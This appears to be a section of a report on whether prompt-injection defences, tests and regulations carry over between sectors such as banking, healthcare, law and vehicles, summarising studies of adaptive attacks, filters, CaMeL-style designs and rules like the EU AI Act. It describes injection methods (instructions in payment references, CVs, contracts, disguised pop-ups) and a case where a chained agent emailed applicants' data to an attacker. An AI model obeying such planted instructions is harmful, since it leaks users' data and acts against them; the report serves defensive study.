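A lower success rate can also reduce the number of attempts. Suppose the bank's thieves keep the full €4,000 and each attempt costs them €150. At a 5% success rate, an attempt brings in €200 on average, so they continue. If the bank halves the rate, an attempt brings in only €100, and they have no reason to continue. Hiding a line of text in a CV costs an applicant almost nothing, so a recruiter who halves the success rate should expect about as many attempts as before.

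## Whether defences, tests and rules carry over

If a bank fixes a flaw in its AI assistant, a hospital benefits only in some cases. A repair to a product that both use protects both, as Microsoft's repair of Copilot did. A filter that works on payment records may fail on patients' letters. A limit on what an assistant can do should work in either place, but it may make the assistant far less useful in one than in the other.

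### What a passed test proves

Testing can prove that a product has a weakness but not that it has none, because an attack that fails in one setting may work in another, and somebody may find a different attack that succeeds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that the most a test can do in a defence's favour is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Test results can put a statistical limit on an attack's success rate, but only for the kind of attack tested. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/*n*. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 injection tests on GPT-5.5 without a success, which would give a limit of about 0.3% if the tests were independent. They were not, because they paired ordinary tasks with only 35 harmful goals. The researchers warn against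 treating this result as evidence of general resistance, since adapted attacks in large-scale testing have succeeded against every leading model tested.

A failed test is therefore more useful to other sectors than a pass. If a bank's assistant followed an instruction placed in a payment reference, a hospital has good reason to test the same attack in referral letters, even though it may not work there. If the bank's assistant passed, the hospital should still run the test unless it uses the same product, with the same settings and tools, on similar text.

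### Attacks adapted to the defence

Most published defences have passed tests against a fixed list of attacks. Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 such defences, using automated search, models trained to write attacks, and a contest with more than 500 people. In the original tests, the reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the 12. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

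Two of the defences change the prompt, one by marking which text to trust and the other by repeating the user's request after the outside material. They let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Against a model trained to ignore planted instructions, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 2% to 96% when the attacks were adapted. Three of the four filters tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71%.

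These attackers had plenty of computing power, and the automated search against filters could see the filter's confidence score, which a hospital would not show to outsiders. However, the people in the contest had limited information and collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. CAISI's staff had seen a similar jump in success when they wrote new attacks for one model.

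A defence can also fail against a new style of attack even when attackers haven't adapted to that defence. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that use websites. Several stopped nearly all the pop-ups in an older benchmark, which stated the harmful request openly. The paper's own pop-ups looked like ordinary sign-in or security notices, and the harmful address was only in the page's code. These pop-ups succeeded 89.3% of the time against an undefended browser agent, and nine of the 11 defences left the rate at 87% or higher.

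SnapGuard was the only defence that greatly reduced the rate on that agent, to 15.9%. This was mostly because plain borders in the screenshots, which had little to do with the attack, triggered its check on image complexity. After up to ten rounds of adaptation per page, the rate rose back to 80.6%. The study's headline average of about 92% for adapted attacks therefore reflects defences that had never worked on these pages more than it reflects adaptation.

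The team then retrained another detector on its attack pages. Attacks on the original pages fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and to 76.7% for the other. A shop would probably switch off a detector that made customers' agents stop at three in four of the shop's own notices.

### Filters on unfamiliar material

Legal contracts are hard for filters to handle because they are full of legitimate orders about what somebody "shall" do. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran 11 filters on 683 commercial contracts and 510 public ones. The worst filter raised a false alarm on 92% of the commercial contracts, and two filters did so on every public one. Some of the others flagged almost no contracts but also missed almost all the attacks. No filter both raised fewer false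 alarms and caught more attacks than a list of five simple text patterns, which caught 22% of the attacks.

Length is part of the problem. The filters read a contract in pieces, and one flagged piece is enough to flag the whole document. Suppose that a filter wrongly flags 2% of pieces. An email that fits in one piece has a 2% chance of a false alarm, but for a contract of 40 pieces the chance is

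1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55%.

A long document can also hide an attack. One filter detected three of four planted instructions when they appeared alone, but caught them only 2% of the time inside a contract. The filters mostly missed instructions written in legal language, even when those appeared alone.

Asking a large language model to check the contract worked much better. Claude Opus 4.8 raised no false alarms and ranked every attacked contract as more suspicious than its clean version. When a cheaper model checked the contracts first and Opus then reviewed its alarms, the two caught 90% of the attacks at less than a sixth of the cost. The researchers work for Ivo AI, which sells contract-review software. They tested a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who studied the checker might do better.

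Specialised material doesn't always cause trouble. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained filters on general prompts and then tried them on four fields, with 250 harmless texts and 250 attacks in each. One of the filters had these results:

| Material | Harmless texts blocked | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions and answers | 0.2% | 99.9% |
| Financial questions and answers | 1.0% | 100% |
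| Program code | 2.9% | 43.5% |
| European human rights cases | 25.4% | 99.2% |

The filter worked adequately on the medical and financial texts, but it blocked too many legal texts and missed most attacks in code. The share of legal texts it blocked varied widely between training runs, but a simpler filter also blocked about 25% of them. The medical texts were questions and answers, so the result may not hold for hospital notes, which look rather different.

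The form of the text may matter more than its subject. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 filters on three benchmarks: AgentDojo (office work, travel, messaging and banking), τ-bench (a retailer and an airline) and BIPIA (emails, tables and code). The table gives the share of attacks that four of the filters caught when set to flag 1% of harmless material.

| Filter | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA |
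|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100% | 37.7% |

A company that chose PIGuard for its BIPIA score would have had almost no protection in the AgentDojo tasks. PIGuard's training data included more than 1,000 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included most of the attack sentences used in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. When those sentences appeared inside an agent's records, PIGuard was no better at detecting them than sentences that were not in its training data. Horizon-Labs's developers trained it on the kind of text that agents receive, and its training data did not overlap with any of the benchmarks.

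The filters' ranking by false alarms was more consistent between AgentDojo and τ-bench than their ranking by attacks caught, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.28. At its normal setting, PIGuard flagged enough harmless material to stop about 60% of AgentDojo's tasks. In one, it flagged a bank system's confirmation of a new password. A hospital could reasonably use another sector's agent tests to rule out filters that raise too many false alarms, but not to pick the one that catches the most attacks.

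Other studies report better transfer. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a filter for planted instructions that wait for a trigger. Its developers trained it on one company's emails, and it separated attacks from harmless text almost perfectly on several other kinds of document. They cut those documents to 100 words, so the test doesn't show how well the filter handles longer ones. *AlignSentinel* (2026) also reports strong results outside its training data. So a filter can carry over, but a buyer needs to see results on documents of the kind and length the filter will handle.

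Training the model itself to resist injections may also have side effects in unfamiliar fields. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) points out that the training examples cover a narrow range of topics, mostly security and conflicting instructions. A model trained on them may then cut short its reasoning on harmless specialist questions.

### Limiting what an agent can do

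Another approach is to limit the damage if the model is fooled. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

CaMeL, a well-known design of this type, uses two language models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and passes results between steps without showing them to the first model. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to their boss, an instruction hidden in the calendar cannot add a step or change the recipient.

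This protection should depend less on the sector than a filter does, because it doesn't have to recognise a hidden instruction, whether in medical or legal language. But the text can still corrupt what the system produces, for example by changing the schedule the boss receives. The right design also depends on the job. For CV screening, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest processing each CV separately so that one can't affect the others. For a medical chatbot, they suggest removing the user's original words before the model writes its answer.

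The cost in usefulness varies a great deal with the work. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes software that labels data as trusted or untrusted and blocks actions that untrusted data could have influenced. With a simple agent, the checks cut the number of genuinely successful injections from 152 to zero. The same checks had very different effects on ordinary tasks:

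| Kind of work | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Team messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% |

These checks reduce usefulness most for agents that act on what they have just read. A bank and a travel agency could get the same security from the checks, but the bank's agent would lose more than half of its usefulness and the travel agency's would lose none. More elaborate designs try to recover some of that usefulness by hiding untrusted text from the planning model until the text is needed.

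Other measurements of the drop in task success also differ by task and model. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success on multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, measured a fall from 61.9% to 30.9% on AgentDojo, though they allowed CaMeL fewer retries than usual. A stricter separation reduced a software-repair agent's success from 61.2% to zero, because the part that could edit the code could not receive any information from the bug report.

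Their own design lets the part that reads untrusted text send the other part a hint of at most 100 or 200 characters. With this design, the agent completed 62.9% of AgentDojo's tasks, slightly more than the unprotected agent, and fixed attacks almost never worked. In team messaging, however, it completed 14 of 21 tasks instead of 19. On software repair, the design roughly doubled the running cost, and an adapted attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. Limiting the hint's length makes attacks harder but, unlike CaMeL's separation, offers no guarantee.

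Defences can also take up staff time. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that tracking untrusted data cuts an agent's requests for human approval by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, while the agent completes as many tasks. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that a better arrangement of agents and tools recovers only part of the lost usefulness.

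A defence's security guarantee may not hold in a new setting. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. One agent read the database, and a second included a summary in its request to the third, which handled messaging. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. In wider tests, such attacks rarely succeeded (0.2%, compared with 12.9% without CaMeL), and none did when the researchers also kept instructions and data separate between agents. A hospital that buys several protected agents therefore still has to check what they pass to each other.

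*INFUSE* reports less encouraging results for two controls of this kind, adapted for agents that run commands on a computer. Neither measurably reduced successful attacks, and one cut usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured. One likely reason attacks did not fall is that an agent with permission to run commands can already do almost anything, so a rule about which tools it may use restricts it very little. *INFUSE* limits its conclusion to its own versions of the controls.

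### General rules and sector rules

Regulators face the same choice as designers of defences. They can write one set of AI rules for all sectors, or add AI to each sector's existing rules.

| Scheme | What it requires in testing | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS | Nothing compulsory; both give testers a list of known attacks | Current NIST version from 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Makers of high-risk systems must protect them against attacks such as poisoning and adversarial examples | Originally August 2026 for most such systems |
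| US medical device law, section 524B | Makers must show reasonable security, list software components and plan how to handle flaws | Since March 2023 |
| UN Regulation 155 on vehicles | Carmakers must test security measures before a model gets approval | In the EU, new models since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, for finance | Selected firms must undergo simulated attacks on live systems at least every three years | Since January 2025 |

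In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules. For uses such as hiring and lending, the rules would apply from December 2027 at the latest. Companies should check which date now applies to them.

General schemes work best for weaknesses that come from the technology itself, such as prompt injection. A hospital with few studies of its own can start from attacks found in office software. Article 15 applies the same requirements to hiring and credit-scoring systems, so a sector can't ignore a risk because nobody there has studied it. CAISI has begun work on standards for AI agents for similar reasons.

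The argument for sector schemes is that risk depends on more than how well a model resists attack. A car's memory for signs, a bank's payment limits and a radiologist's second look all change what an attack can achieve, and a general test would miss them. The financial rules come closest to testing such safeguards, because the simulated attackers have to get past the firm's real systems and staff. The results on filters and restrictive designs also support testing in context, since both worked much better for some kinds of work than for others.

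Sector laws and general AI rules both leave gaps. None of the three sector laws in the table mentions adversarial examples or prompt injection, so a firm could pass a security test in which nobody tried to fool its model. Article 15 of the EU AI Act names several attacks on AI but leaves much of the testing method to technical standards, and the Act as adopted leaves vehicles largely to vehicle law. A sensible test would run the attacks listed in the general schemes on the complete product, with the sector's own documents and controls.

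### How a flaw found in one sector reaches another

Fixes carry over from one sector to another most clearly when the flaw is in a product that both use. The finder tells the supplier, the supplier repairs the product, and a public identification number lets customers look up the flaw. If the supplier can make the repair on its own servers, as with EchoLeak, even customers who never hear of the flaw are protected.

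Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of most connected products to report flaws that attackers are actively using. They must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and inform affected users. But the Act excludes medical devices and vehicles that have their own EU rules, even though healthcare and transport are two of the sectors where a warning from elsewhere might matter most.

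Banks, hospitals and carmakers each have groups in which members share security information. These groups help banks warn each other, but a bank's warning won't necessarily reach a hospital. MITRE's catalogue is open to every sector, but somebody has to submit the case, and the hospital's staff have to recognise that an attack on a payment assistant is relevant to them.

The largest gap is for weaknesses that aren't specific to one product. Blue41 reported its attack to bunq, and bunq fixed its own assistant. No supplier had a fix to send to other banks, let alone to a hospital whose assistant reads referral letters. The hospital would learn of the problem only because Blue41 chose to publish it. Nobody has to tell a law firm, either, that a filter sold for general use flags nearly every contract.

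A report of a flaw would be more useful to other sectors if it also described the conditions that made the attack possible. For bunq, those conditions were that an outsider could write the transfer description, the text reached the model together with its instructions, the existing filters missed it, and the assistant could show the customer a link. A hospital could check its own assistant for each of these conditions in an afternoon, without knowing anything about banking.
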